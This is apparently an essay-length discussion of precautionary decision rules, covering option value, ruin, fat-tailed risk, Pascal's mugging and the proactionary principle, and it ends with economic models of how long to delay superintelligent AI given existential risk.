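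The principle works less well when the benefits are enormous because, in this simple form, it has no equivalent of Gardiner's restriction on gains. If the worst case is a worldwide collapse of harvests, the principle would reject the microbe even if it were certain to cure cancer as long as the harvests didn't fail. Sunstein says only that regulators "might well do best" to follow maximin under uncertainty, so he allows for exceptions. But a regulator who makes an exception because the benefits are so large is no longer following the principle.

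The answer can change if going without the technology is also catastrophic. Suppose a spreading crop disease could destroy more food than the microbe could, and only the microbe would stop it. Refusing now has the worse worst case, so the principle favors release. Like Jonas's exception for technologies that rescue people from a great evil, this reasoning gives a technology's promoters a strong motive to exaggerate the disaster it would prevent.

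Gardiner, Steel and Sunstein all avoid paralysis, but none of them has found a rule for deciding when a benefit is large enough to justify a credible risk of catastrophe. Gardiner's principle does not apply if people care a great deal about the gain. Steel's counts benefits mainly when they prevent harm, and Sunstein's, in its simple form, ignores them. People don't need such a rule if they can agree that no gain could compensate for the loss. In other cases they have to weigh the benefit against the danger, even though their estimates of the probabilities are poor.

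### Is precaution irrational?

In 2006, Peterson raised a different objection, arguing that no serious precautionary principle can serve as a decision rule because any such principle conflicts with reasonable conditions on rational choice.

One of these is an Archimedean condition, which implies, roughly, that no outcome is so bad that people must avoid even the tiniest chance of it whatever they have to give up. People seem to accept this when they risk being run over to cross a road for a coffee. Someone who put avoiding death ahead of every other aim could not cross. A precautionary principle that gives absolute priority to avoiding catastrophe would likewise require a whole society to give up any benefit that made catastrophe even slightly more likely.

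*Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* rejects three of Peterson's premises. It argues that his treatment of uncertainty is not general enough, that his formulation of the precautionary principle is disputable, and that the Archimedean condition is doubtful because some values may be incommensurable, meaning people cannot measure them on a single scale. Perhaps enough coffee can compensate for a small risk to one's own life, but it does not follow that some amount can compensate for a risk to humanity's existence.

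Randall also replies that Peterson assumes people can list all the possible outcomes, rank them, and say which are more likely than others. People who could do that would have little need for a precautionary principle, so it is not surprising that a rule meant for badly informed people performs poorly under that assumption.

These replies show that Peterson has not refuted every precautionary principle. For example, a rule that counts harms double doesn't violate the Archimedean condition, because a large enough benefit can still outweigh the harm. The condition is a problem only for rules that give catastrophe absolute priority.

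Defenders of an absolute rule can deny the condition, but then they have to accept the consequences. Suppose scientists could show that closing every café in the world would lower the chance of human extinction by one in a trillion. If nothing may outweigh the survival of humanity, the cafés must close. Randall's reply helps only as long as nobody can make such an estimate.

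## Irreversible loss, the value of waiting and very small probabilities

People who would keep the cafés open can still want caution with dangerous technology, and they may not need a precautionary principle to justify it. Calculating expected value gives equal weight to losses and gains of the same size, yet it often supports more caution than the odds suggest at first glance. This happens when a loss would be permanent and people could learn more before risking it. It also happens when the worst outcome is so large that it dominates the calculation despite being very improbable, though in such cases the same arithmetic can lead to absurd conclusions.

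### What people gain by waiting

Two papers published in 1974 explained why it matters whether a loss is permanent. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* dealt with developing wild land, and Claude Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* used the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. A planner who leaves a forest standing this year can still build the road next year, but if he builds it this year he cannot get the old forest back. If he expects to learn more about what the forest is worth, leaving it alone for now has an advantage.

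Economists call this advantage option value, or sometimes quasi-option value. It is what people gain by keeping a choice open until they know more. Henry showed that a planner who replaces each uncertain value with its average will take irreversible steps too often, even if he doesn't dislike risk.

Suppose a company could deploy a new technology this year. The technology has a 90% chance of being safe and bringing a gain of 100, and a 10% chance of causing a permanent loss of 600. If the company waits a year, it gives up 20 of the gain, but its tests may reveal whether the technology is dangerous.

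| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Deploy now | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 600 = 30 |
| Wait a year and learn the truth | 0.9 × 80 = 72 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, then deploy | 0.9 × 80 − 0.1 × 600 = 12 |
| Never deploy | 0 |

A company that had to make a final decision now should deploy, because 30 is better than 0. But if the tests would settle the question, it should wait, because it can then deploy only if the technology is safe. The option value is 72 − 30 = 42. This conclusion does not require giving the loss of 600 any extra weight.

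If the tests would reveal nothing, the company should deploy now, since a year's delay would reduce the expected value from 30 to 12. As the OECD's *Quasi-option value* notes, delay gains nothing if people cannot resolve their ignorance. But even imperfect tests can justify waiting. If the tests never raise a false alarm and would catch a dangerous technology 30% of the time, waiting and deploying now are equally good. If they would catch it more often, the company should wait.

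Delay can also be worthwhile when nobody learns anything from it, if engineers use the year to make the technology safer. Reducing the chance of the loss from 10% to 7% would be enough, because waiting would then be worth 0.93 × 80 − 0.07 × 600 = 32.4. Anyone who proposes a delay should therefore be able to say what people will find out or fix in the meantime, and should have reason to think that the company will act on the results. If the company would deploy regardless of the results, waiting is worth 12 however good the tests are.

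The case for waiting depends on the loss being permanent. Suppose the company could switch off a dangerous technology after losing only 50. Deploying now would then be worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50 = 85, which is better than waiting, and the company would learn whether the technology is dangerous by using it. Some dangers, such as a drug's rarest side effects, only appear in use, and people usually learn more about those from a small trial they can stop than from another year in the laboratory.

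#### Permanent losses on both sides

Sunstein uses this idea to support a separate precautionary principle for irreversible harms. He argues that regulators should be willing to pay something to keep their options open, much as an investor pays for the right to buy a share later. He also recognises that regulation can have irreversible costs. For example, an electricity company that replaces its power stations to meet a new rule cannot get its money back if the rule proves unnecessary.

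Option value therefore supports precaution less reliably than it first appears to, because it favours whichever choice is easier to undo, and that is not always refusing a technology. Waiting for better climate science avoids spending that might prove wasteful, but greenhouse gases build up in the meantime. A patient who dies while regulators study a drug is also a permanent loss.

In one study that the OECD reviews, researchers asked 158 people what they would pay to clean up Clear Lake in Iowa. They estimated that respondents would need compensation of more than 75% of what they would pay on average to commit immediately instead of waiting a year to learn more. In this case the value of waiting counted against protecting the environment, though the sample was small and the money hypothetical.

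Option value can also be too small to matter much. A study of forests in Costa Rica found that it justified some extra conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how much the forests benefit the rest of the world. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues on theoretical grounds that the case for holding back from irreversible investments applies more widely than economists had recognised, but fails if people are very unwilling to accept less now in return for more later.

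### Ruin

Some losses are permanent in a stronger sense, because nobody is left to make the next decision. A gambler who has lost his whole fortune cannot win it back, however good the later bets are. Suppose humanity faces a 1% chance of destruction each year. Its chance of surviving a century is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

A 1% risk sounds tolerable for one year, but over a century destruction is more likely than survival.

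Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, base their version of the principle on risks of total ruin. They consider a one-off risk of one in 10,000. If taking that risk is reasonable, taking a second seems equally reasonable, and so does taking a third. After 10,000 such risks the chance of survival is about 37%, although nobody would have accepted a 63% chance of ruin all at once. They conclude that people must treat any genuine risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable".

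The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion goes too far. Someone who takes a one-in-10,000 risk only once has a 99.99% chance of surviving. Even a risk that never disappears need not be fatal if it shrinks fast enough. If the 1% yearly risk halved every year, the chance of surviving forever would be about 98%. The argument does hold against a policy of accepting such risks whenever they come up, so before accepting one, people should ask how many more like it will follow.

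As with the asteroid mission, refusing a technology can be the more dangerous choice. Suppose the 1% yearly danger already exists, and a new technology would reduce it to 0.1% but has a 5% chance of destroying humanity when first switched on. The chance of surviving the century with the technology is 0.95 × 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 86%, compared with 37% without it.

Taleb and colleagues have a second argument, which doesn't depend on repetition. They measure harm by adding up the destruction over all the time it lasts. Because ruin lasts forever, they treat its harm as infinite. Even a tiny chance of infinite harm outweighs any finite benefit, so they conclude that cost-benefit analysis is useless for such risks.

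They try to avoid paralysis by applying the principle only to harms that could spread worldwide and be irreversible. They exempt nuclear power on a modest scale because accidents are local and scientists have studied them extensively. They argue that governments should severely restrict genetically modified crops, which can spread and crossbreed with wild plants.

A permanent loss is not necessarily infinite, though. It is as large as the future it removes, and life on Earth would have ended eventually anyway, because the sun is slowly getting hotter. The distinction matters because any nonzero chance of an infinite loss gives an infinite expected loss, so the size of the probability would make no difference.

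### Fat tails

Even without infinite values, expected value is hard to calculate when nobody knows how bad the worst outcomes could be. No adult weighs ten times the average, but Taleb and colleagues point out that one person can be richer than the poorest two billion together. Wealth has what statisticians call a fat tail, which means roughly that the probability of an extreme value shrinks only slowly as the value gets larger.

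Suppose there is a 10% chance of a loss of 10, and a loss ten times as large is always a hundred times less likely. Losses of 10, 100 and 1,000 then add 1, 0.1 and 0.01 to the expected loss, so one can safely ignore the largest disasters. If a loss ten times as large is instead only ten times less likely, each larger loss adds another 1, and the total depends entirely on the largest loss one includes.

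In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the economist Martin Weitzman (2009) argued that climate change may resemble the second case. From 22 published studies of how much the world would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled, he took a 5% chance of more than 7°C and a 1% chance of more than 10°C. After allowing for gases that thawing soils might release as the planet warmed, he used a 5% chance of more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, but called these estimates "unbelievably crude".

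His main result, which he called the dismal theorem, is more general. Scientists have never observed a civilisation on a planet 10°C warmer, so they have to estimate how wrong their predictions could be, as well as the warming itself. This extra uncertainty fattens the tail. Losing a given amount of income also hurts people more the poorer they are. In Weitzman's model, as disasters get larger, their harm grows faster than their probability falls, so there is no upper limit to what people should give up now to secure a little more income in the future.

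Getting a usable answer requires assuming a limit on how bad the outcome can be, and the answer depends heavily on that limit. In one of Weitzman's examples, people value the survival of civilisation at 1,000 times their yearly consumption. They should then be willing to give up about 83% of that consumption to remove a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. If they value survival at only 100 times their yearly consumption, which is roughly the ratio he gives for an individual life, the same formula yields about 33%, and few people could say which ratio is closer to the truth.

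Weitzman describes the theorem as a "generalized precautionary principle", but he derives it from ordinary expected-utility theory, not from a separate rule about precaution. He admits he does not know how much extra caution it justifies. He argues most firmly that economists should not treat a probability as zero just because it is small and imprecise. In a later defence, Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technical details.

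#### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, agreed that the choice of probability distribution matters a great deal, but concluded that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. According to Rendall (2017), in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, Nordhaus also argued that the catastrophe would require an improbably sensitive climate, improbably high damage from warming, and governments and scientists who stayed improbably complacent as the danger signs accumulated.

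The point about complacency is good if people can still correct course after the signs appear. Weitzman doubts they can, because the climate responds to greenhouse gases with delays of up to several centuries. As with the company's tests, information is useful only if it comes while people can still act on it.

Nordhaus was also right to doubt the most extreme temperatures. In 2021 the UN's climate panel concluded that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would very likely cause between 2°C and 5°C of warming, which makes Weitzman's figures look too high. His theorem does not depend on those figures, but the change shows how research can lower the estimated probability of extreme outcomes.

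Weitzman had a further reply, which Rendall develops. Suppose two advisers seem about equally credible, and only one of them thinks you need full fire insurance. Weitzman denied that you should simply toss a coin. In a version of Rendall's example, the calmer adviser puts the yearly chance of losing the house at one in 10,000 and the other puts it at one in 1,000. You think there is a 60% chance that the calmer one is right. Your overall estimate is therefore

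0.6 × 0.0001 + 0.4 × 0.001 = 0.00046.

If the insurance is worth $500,000 to you after a fire, its expected value is $230 a year, so it is worth buying for $200 even though you think the calmer adviser is probably right.

This is the most sensible reading of Jonas's priority of the bad forecast, but it sets limits that Jonas did not accept. If you gave the alarming adviser only a 5% chance of being right, the insurance would be worth about $73, which is too little to justify buying it.

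### How probable does a danger have to be?

People who disagree about the exact probability of a danger can sometimes still agree on what to do, because they only need to know whether it is above a certain threshold. Suppose a loss of size *L* has probability *p*, and a response that costs *c* would prevent it. The response is worth its cost if *p* × *L* is greater than *c*, which means that

*p* > *c* / *L*.

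The food agency with the suspect cheese applied this rule by acting on any chance of contamination above 50/1,000, or 5%. If a response works only with probability *r*, the threshold rises to *c* / (*r* × *L*).

The philosopher Huw Price (2023) proposes his title, *Big Bang, Low Bar*, as a slogan for the same idea, that the greater the possible damage, the less probable it has to be before people should take it seriously. He compares this to medicine and law. Emergency doctors treat many people with chest pain as possible heart patients because missing a heart attack is so dangerous, and criminal courts require strong proof of guilt because convicting an innocent person is so bad.

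Price criticizes an editorial in the journal *Nature* that dismissed talk of existential risk from AI as fearmongering. He points out that some leading researchers take the danger seriously, and argues that *Nature* could not have had enough evidence to dismiss their worries with the confidence that such large stakes require. He does not claim that the danger is real.

He illustrates the danger of ignoring warnings with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who thought the weather was too cold for the rubber seals in its boosters. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of one in 100,000. Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the accident, found that engineers put the risk at about one in 100. Flying might have been reasonable if the managers' figure had been right, so a good decision rule would not have helped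 them much when that figure was a thousand times too low.

But the slogan leaves out *c*. If we value each of the eight billion people now alive at $10 million, human extinction would be a loss of $80 quadrillion. An $8 million inquiry with a one-in-1,000 chance of preventing extinction would be worthwhile if the danger's probability were above one in ten million. A ban that cost $8 trillion and was certain to work would be worthwhile only if that probability were above one in 10,000. Somebody who puts the probability at one in a million should therefore support the inquiry and oppose the ban.

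Price moves too quickly from whether a danger is worth investigating to how much risk is acceptable. He suggests one in ten million, roughly the rate of serious accidents per commercial flight, as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. Even if a very small risk is worth investigating, how much risk people should accept also depends on what they would gain from the technology and what dangers they would face without it.

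### When any story is enough

As *L* increases, the threshold falls towards zero. A person who wants to stop something can then make up for a lack of evidence by describing a larger disaster.

Suppose a stranger demands $10 and threatens to destroy ten billion planets, each with eight billion inhabitants, if you refuse. You think there is one chance in a million billion that he is telling the truth. Refusing him then means 80,000 expected deaths, so if you decide by expected value, you should pay. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging.

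One reply is that the probability should fall as the threat grows. The stranger can easily add ten more zeros to his threat, and the extra zeros are not evidence that he can carry it out. This seems right, although it is hard to say how fast the probability should fall. The reply also does not apply to every large danger. Inspectors can check the size of a nuclear arsenal, for example, while the stranger can make up any number he likes.

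Another reply is to ignore every probability below some cutoff, such as one in a million. Most people do something like this in daily life. But a society that ignored a million separate one-in-a-million risks of extinction would have only a 37% chance of surviving them all. Applying the cutoff to the total risk from a whole class of activities is safer, but someone still has to estimate the small risks to add them up.

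#### Pascal and the rival infinities

The trouble is worse if the stakes are infinite, as in Pascal's wager. Infinity multiplied by any positive number is infinity, so even a small chance of eternal bliss gives belief in God an infinite expected value. But as Rendall explains, citing the philosopher Alan Hájek, everything else you might do also has infinite expected value. If you ignore the wager and go out for a hamburger, there is some chance you will end up believing in God anyway. The possibility of a god who punishes believers also gives belief an infinite expected loss.

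The same objection applies to Taleb and colleagues' infinite harms. Banning modified crops presumably has some tiny chance of leading to a famine, then a war between nuclear powers, and finally human extinction. If extinction is infinitely bad, the ban has the same infinite expected harm as the crops. Confining the principle to worldwide ruin doesn't help, since a nuclear war could cause that too.

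They could reply that crops spread by a known biological process, whereas the route from a ban to extinction is far-fetched, but this difference in probability does not matter once both harms are infinite. The danger of the crops is also disputed. Weitzman, who takes fat tails just as seriously, thinks modified genes are unlikely to overrun wild plants because nature has already tried countless genetic combinations. Taleb and colleagues answer that natural mutations begin locally and usually die out there, while farmers can plant an engineered crop across a continent within a few years. A theory of ruin cannot settle this disagreement without biological evidence.

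#### An enormous but finite loss

Rendall's solution is to treat human extinction or the devastation of the planet as a finite loss, though far greater than any in recorded history, so that probabilities matter again. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions could conceivably cause a depression, bring militarists to power and end in nuclear war, while continuing to emit could ruin the climate. If both losses are finite and about equally large, we can choose by comparing their probabilities, and Rendall thinks continuing to emit is much more likely to lead to catastrophe.

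He argues that this gives Jonas's imperative a new justification. Jonas meant it as an alternative to weighing costs and benefits, but people who do weigh them should also give enormous weight to avoiding a permanent catastrophe. They might get better results by following a simple rule against apocalyptic gambles than by calculating the odds each time. The *Challenger* case supports this, because the people who wanted to launch also estimated a far lower risk.

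This keeps a useful part of Jonas's argument, but not his absolute ban. A rule adopted because it usually produces the best results should allow exceptions where it clearly does not, and a finite loss can in principle be outweighed. Rendall also has to limit the rule to a few dangers, such as nuclear war and extreme climate change, that pass much the same tests as the 1974 warning about the ozone layer. He would not extend it to everything that might threaten what Jonas called the essence of humanity.

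Rendall then tests this limit with a case in which television signals might attract aliens, who might save humanity or destroy it. The two chances are very unlikely to be exactly equal. Rendall asks whether people should stop broadcasting *The Simpsons* if destruction seems even slightly more likely.

He does not dismiss the question, and points out that serious people have worried about equally strange possibilities. Arthur Compton, a leader of the wartime atomic bomb project, considered a chance of about three in a million that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. About 2.3 billion people were alive at the time, so that chance amounted to some 7,000 expected deaths, fewer than died in the war each day. As in Patrick Lin's example, the risk looks too great mainly to someone who also counts later generations.

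The two cases differ in how much people could learn, though. Physicists could calculate whether a specific reaction would sustain itself and ignite the atmosphere. Nobody has comparable evidence about aliens' intentions. One clever argument could reverse a hunch that they are slightly more likely to be hostile, and a government that acted on each new hunch would repeatedly shut down and restart television broadcasts.

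## The cost of benefits forgone

Shutting down a technology that could cure diseases would lead to deaths, a far more serious loss than the entertainment people would miss without television. The case against giving dangers extra weight starts from those deaths. While people wait for a useful technology, some of them die and others stay poor. These losses are less visible than an accident, and a rule based only on the harm an action might do leaves them out. Someone who follows such a rule may therefore choose delay even when the delay kills more people than it protects.

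Suppose a regulator approves a heart drug and its side effects kill 100 people. Journalists can find their families. If she instead spends an extra year checking a drug that would have prevented 10,000 fatal heart attacks in that time, nobody can tell which of the people who died would have lived, so their families don't know whether the delay was to blame. The deaths that some researchers attribute to closing nuclear power stations are hard to see for the same reason.

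An opportunity cost is what people give up by choosing one course over another. Econlib (2007) argues that the progress people miss by preventing a change is as much a cost as the losses they suffer by allowing one. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, reports Sunstein's suspicion that loss aversion makes people more likely to overlook this cost. People dislike losing things more than they enjoy gaining them, so they concentrate on what a new technology might take away.

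But the risks of a technology are sometimes harder to see than its benefits. Ethics Unwrapped adds that opponents of regulation can be swayed by profits they expect soon and neglect a catastrophe that is still hypothetical. A company that stands to earn billions from an early launch will notice how much money it loses by waiting. People are more likely to overlook benefits to scattered strangers, such as next year's heart patients, who don't yet know they will need a new drug.

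### The proactionary principle

The philosopher Max More wanted a rule that counts these losses. He helped found transhumanism, the movement to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing. *The Proactionary Principle* (2005) grew out of a 2004 meeting that his Extropy Institute held to criticise the precautionary principle. In it, More asks decision-makers to estimate the opportunities they would lose by abandoning a technology, to treat technological risks on the same basis as natural ones, and to reconsider restrictions when conditions may have changed.

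More's principle also reverses the burden of proof. More argues that because freedom to innovate is valuable, the burden "belongs to those who propose restrictive measures". The Wingspread statement requires a company to show that its new pesticide is safe, whereas More's principle requires a ministry that wants to ban the pesticide to show that the danger is serious enough to justify a ban, after allowing for the crops that farmers would lose to insects.

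Counting the lost crops corrects a real omission, but moving the burden of proof to the ministry replaces a permanent presumption against innovation with a permanent presumption in favour of it, which is no better justified. If nobody knows whether the pesticide is dangerous, farmers may use it simply because the ministry has not proved it dangerous. The burden should depend on which mistake would do more harm, as the examples of the suspect cheese and the medicine for dying patients showed.

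More's other rules also work badly for an existential catastrophe. He would consider restrictions only when a harm is both severe and significantly probable, and would deal with proven threats before hypothetical ones. A 0.1% chance of human extinction might count as too improbable and too hypothetical, although it amounts to eight million expected deaths among people now alive. He also prefers compensation and repair to prohibition, which is sensible for a polluted river, but after an extinction nobody would be left to give or receive compensation.

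More supports his principle with history, arguing that strict precaution would have deprived people of chlorinated water, electricity and X-rays. He may be right, but none of these could have ended humanity. People can only look back on risks that somebody survived, so a good record with survivable technologies is weak evidence about a technology that might kill everyone.

The sociologist Steve Fuller and the lawyer Veronika Lipińska developed More's idea into a political philosophy in their book *The Proactionary Imperative* (2014). Breakthrough Institute's *The Proactionary Principle* traces precaution to an early nineteenth-century German forestry rule that required each generation to leave the next a comparable supply of wood, and it finds the same static view of the world in precaution today. Proactionary critics want governments to put promoting humanity ahead of protecting it.

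This shifts the burden of proof further than More's rule, which requires a government to justify a ban. If promoting humanity comes first, a government that bans nothing must also justify leaving things as they are, because it is failing to improve them.

### How much safety must a delay buy?

People can compare the two kinds of loss without settling who bears the burden of proof, since a delay and a catastrophe both cost lives. Suppose that delaying a technology by a year costs *D* lives and lowers the chance of human extinction by *q*. If we count only the eight billion people now alive, the delay saves lives on balance when

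*q* × 8 billion > *D*.

If the delay results in one million deaths, it is justified when it cuts the chance of extinction by more than 0.0125 percentage points. If it results in 60 million deaths, the reduction must exceed 0.75 percentage points.

About 60 million people die each year from all causes, so only a technology that ended almost all death as soon as it arrived could save that many. A vaccine that eliminated malaria, which kills around 600,000 people a year, would be closer to the first case. The promised benefit may also never come. If the technology has only a 50% chance of saving the 60 million, the expected loss from delay is 30 million lives and the break-even figure falls to 0.375%.

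These figures refer to the reduction in risk, not the total risk. If a technology has a 10% chance of ending humanity, a year's delay that results in 60 million deaths must lower that chance to 9.25% to break even. If the chance is only 0.5%, no such delay can make up for those deaths, because even removing the risk completely would save just 40 million lives in expectation. Each further year of delay must also reduce the risk by another 0.75 percentage points, and later years may achieve less than the first.

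The break-even figure falls to about 0.19% if we count years of life instead of lives. Extinction would take about 40 years from the average living person, for a total of 320 billion years. People who die during a delay are mostly old or ill, and many technologies would give them only a few more years. If each of them loses ten years, 60 million deaths add up to 600 million years.

The figure would still be 0.75% if the technology stopped ageing. If everyone could otherwise expect another 1,400 years, a year's delay would deprive 60 million people of those years and extinction would deprive eight billion, which is the same ratio as before. Longer lives are a strong reason to build the technology eventually, but they don't by themselves make a year's delay harder to justify.

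Counting future generations lowers the figure much more. Suppose a trillion people would live after us if humanity survived.

| What we count | Delay costs 1 million lives | Delay costs 60 million lives |
|---|---|---|
| Lives of people now alive | 1 in 8,000 | 0.75%, or 1 in 133 |
| Years of life, with 10 lost in each death from delay and 40 in each death from extinction | 1 in 32,000 | 0.19%, or 1 in 533 |
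| Lives of people now alive and a trillion later people | about 1 in a million | about 1 in 17,000 |

### Astronomical waste

The number of later people could be far greater than a trillion. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined humanity settling the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. He estimated that it contains about 10¹³ stars and supposed that ten billion people could live around each one. On those assumptions, every second of delay forfeits more than ten trillion potential lives. If computers could run simulated minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives per second.

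Bostrom argues that utilitarians who want the largest total of well-being should put reducing existential risk ahead of speed, even though bringing the settlement forward by one second would do more good than any charity. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of that time, whereas extinction loses all of it. If humanity could use the stars for a billion years, 1% of that future would be ten million years. Bostrom concludes that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

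The argument depends on a pause only delaying the benefits. If the pause never ended, or made extinction more likely in some other way, the same reasoning would count against it. The argument also depends on counting the creation of extra happy people as a benefit comparable to saving existing ones, which many people reject.

Even people who accept that value may not want a government to act on it. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley object that the appeal to future generations would require reducing existential risk even if people now alive had to make extreme sacrifices. They think democratic governments cannot base policy on such a demand, and argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

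Bostrom also considered utilitarians who care only about people who exist now or will exist whatever we do. If none of these people could live to enjoy the distant future, extinction would be a disaster on roughly the scale of world poverty, hunger and disease, and preventing it would be one important aim among several. If advanced medicine might keep some of them alive for much longer, they would have more to lose from both extinction and delays in technology. A person who dies of old age in 2050 gets nothing from a technology that arrives safely in 2060. People with this view therefore have to balance speed against safety.

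### Timing superintelligence for people now alive

Twenty-three years later, Bostrom tried to work out that balance in a working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which counts only people alive today. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have a risky operation. The patient is likely to die soon without it, and 170,000 people already die every day. He rejects the comparison of superintelligent AI with Russian roulette, because a person who declines to play is safe.

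His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People have about 40 years left on average. If a successful launch gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. When the launch carries a chance *x* of killing everybody, it increases life expectancy as long as

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

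Few people would accept a 97% chance of extinction. Bostrom's calculation does not show that they should, because it assumes that a year of life is worth the same to someone with 1,300 years left as to someone with two, and it leaves out the option of launching later.

Bostrom's next model adds that option. The initial risk *p* falls by a fixed percentage each year as researchers make AI safer. Until the launch people die at a yearly rate *m*₀, and after a successful launch at a much lower rate *m*₁. The delay that gives them the most expected years of life is

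*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

where *r* is the speed of safety progress as a continuous rate (about 0.105 if the risk falls by 10% a year). If the fraction in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time to launch is now. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these delays, among others:

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 95% |
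|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |

The longest delays are justified when safety improves at an intermediate rate. If safety doesn't improve, waiting gains nothing, and if it improves very quickly, the risk soon becomes so low that further waiting isn't worth the deaths that occur in the meantime.

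Some of the results are sensitive to the assumptions. With a 50% initial risk and no safety progress, valuing each future year 3% less than the year before changes the answer from "launch now" to "never". If the risk falls by 1% a year, the same discount changes the answer from "launch now" to "wait 29 years". But if life after a successful launch would also be twice as good, the answer in both cases returns to "launch now".

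The death rate matters even more for short delays. Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 1 in 40, or 2.5% a year, which gives the right average of 40 remaining years. But deaths are concentrated in old age, and only about 0.75% of people die each year. The model therefore assumes more than three times the actual death rate in the first years of waiting. With 0.75% in the formula, an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year justifies a wait of about eleven years instead of eight months. Eleven years is somewhat too long, because the people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age, but the result suggests that Bostrom's case for haste is weaker than his table implies.

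Bostrom also considers when a pause would be most useful. He expects rapid safety progress just after a system is finished, because researchers could probably learn more from it than from its predecessors. He also allows for tests, which give people a reason to wait and launch only if the results are good. In many versions of the model, the best course is what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the system quickly and then waiting a few months or years before deploying it widely.

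Bostrom says that the analysis in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* does not by itself support any particular policy. A commenter in the online discussion of the paper expects people to quote it in favour of acceleration anyway, although the calculation leaves out almost every moral and practical problem. A reply in that discussion says that the interests of existing people are one part of a more complicated view and worth studying separately. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as an argument for speeding up AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

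### Growth against existential risk

Bostrom's results come mostly from longer lives, whereas the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk people should accept for greater wealth. In the first model of *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), each year of using advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of extinction. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. Another year of AI is therefore worthwhile, because the 10% gain in consumption exceeds the expected loss of 6% (1% × 6). If the yearly risk is 2%, the expected loss is 12% and people should stop using AI immediately.

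Even at 1%, they should eventually stop. As people get richer, an extra dollar does less for them, so they should be willing to give up more dollars for a year of life. Once a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption, the loss equals the gain. How long this takes depends on how fast extra consumption loses value. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, people should use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk of extinction.

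In Jones's second model, society faces a one-time risk of extinction when it adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year. The table shows the highest risk worth accepting.

| Each doubling of consumption adds | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost as much as the last | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| Half as much as the last | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
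| A quarter as much as the last | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

In the second and third rows, there is a limit to how much wealth can improve a life, so even infinite consumption justifies only a small risk. Longer lives can justify a larger risk because they are the same kind of good that extinction takes away, and they don't lose value as extra money does. Jones assumes here that AI would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The smaller figures are more appropriate for readers who doubt that assumption.

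Giving more weight to the distant future lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% in the second row, where consumption is infinite and death rates don't change. If AI also halves the death rate, the same extra weight raises the acceptable risk from about 30% to 91%. This increase occurs because Jones compares using AI now with never using it, so a refusal deprives every later generation of longer lives. In *Astronomical Waste*, caring about the future favours caution because Bostrom compares using a technology now with using it later, when later generations would still benefit. A society that can wait ten years and then adopt a safer AI has no reason to accept a 91% risk now.

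Jones agrees that delay may be best while people can still make AI safer, and says his calculations apply once they can't. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, also considers a pause for safety work and continued growth without AI, and finds a weaker case for accepting large risks. Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. He notes that many people disagree, and their view would lower the risk worth accepting.

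The same approach can justify large spending on safety. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's income per head. In most of the scenarios it considers, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is worthwhile even if future generations are given no weight. People who weigh harms and benefits equally can therefore still want much more work on the dangers.

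### What the death toll leaves out

#### Late benefits and final losses

Defenders of delay point out that postponed benefits can still arrive, whereas extinction is permanent. Critics reply that the benefits arrive too late for anyone who dies in the meantime, as Amodei's father did, and that those deaths are just as permanent.

Bostrom warns that a temporary pause could become a permanent ban, or drive the work to less careful developers. Mandel (2023), in *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception*, adds that an overly cautious civilisation might block the technology it needed to prevent a later extinction, though he also notes that small risks from technology add up.

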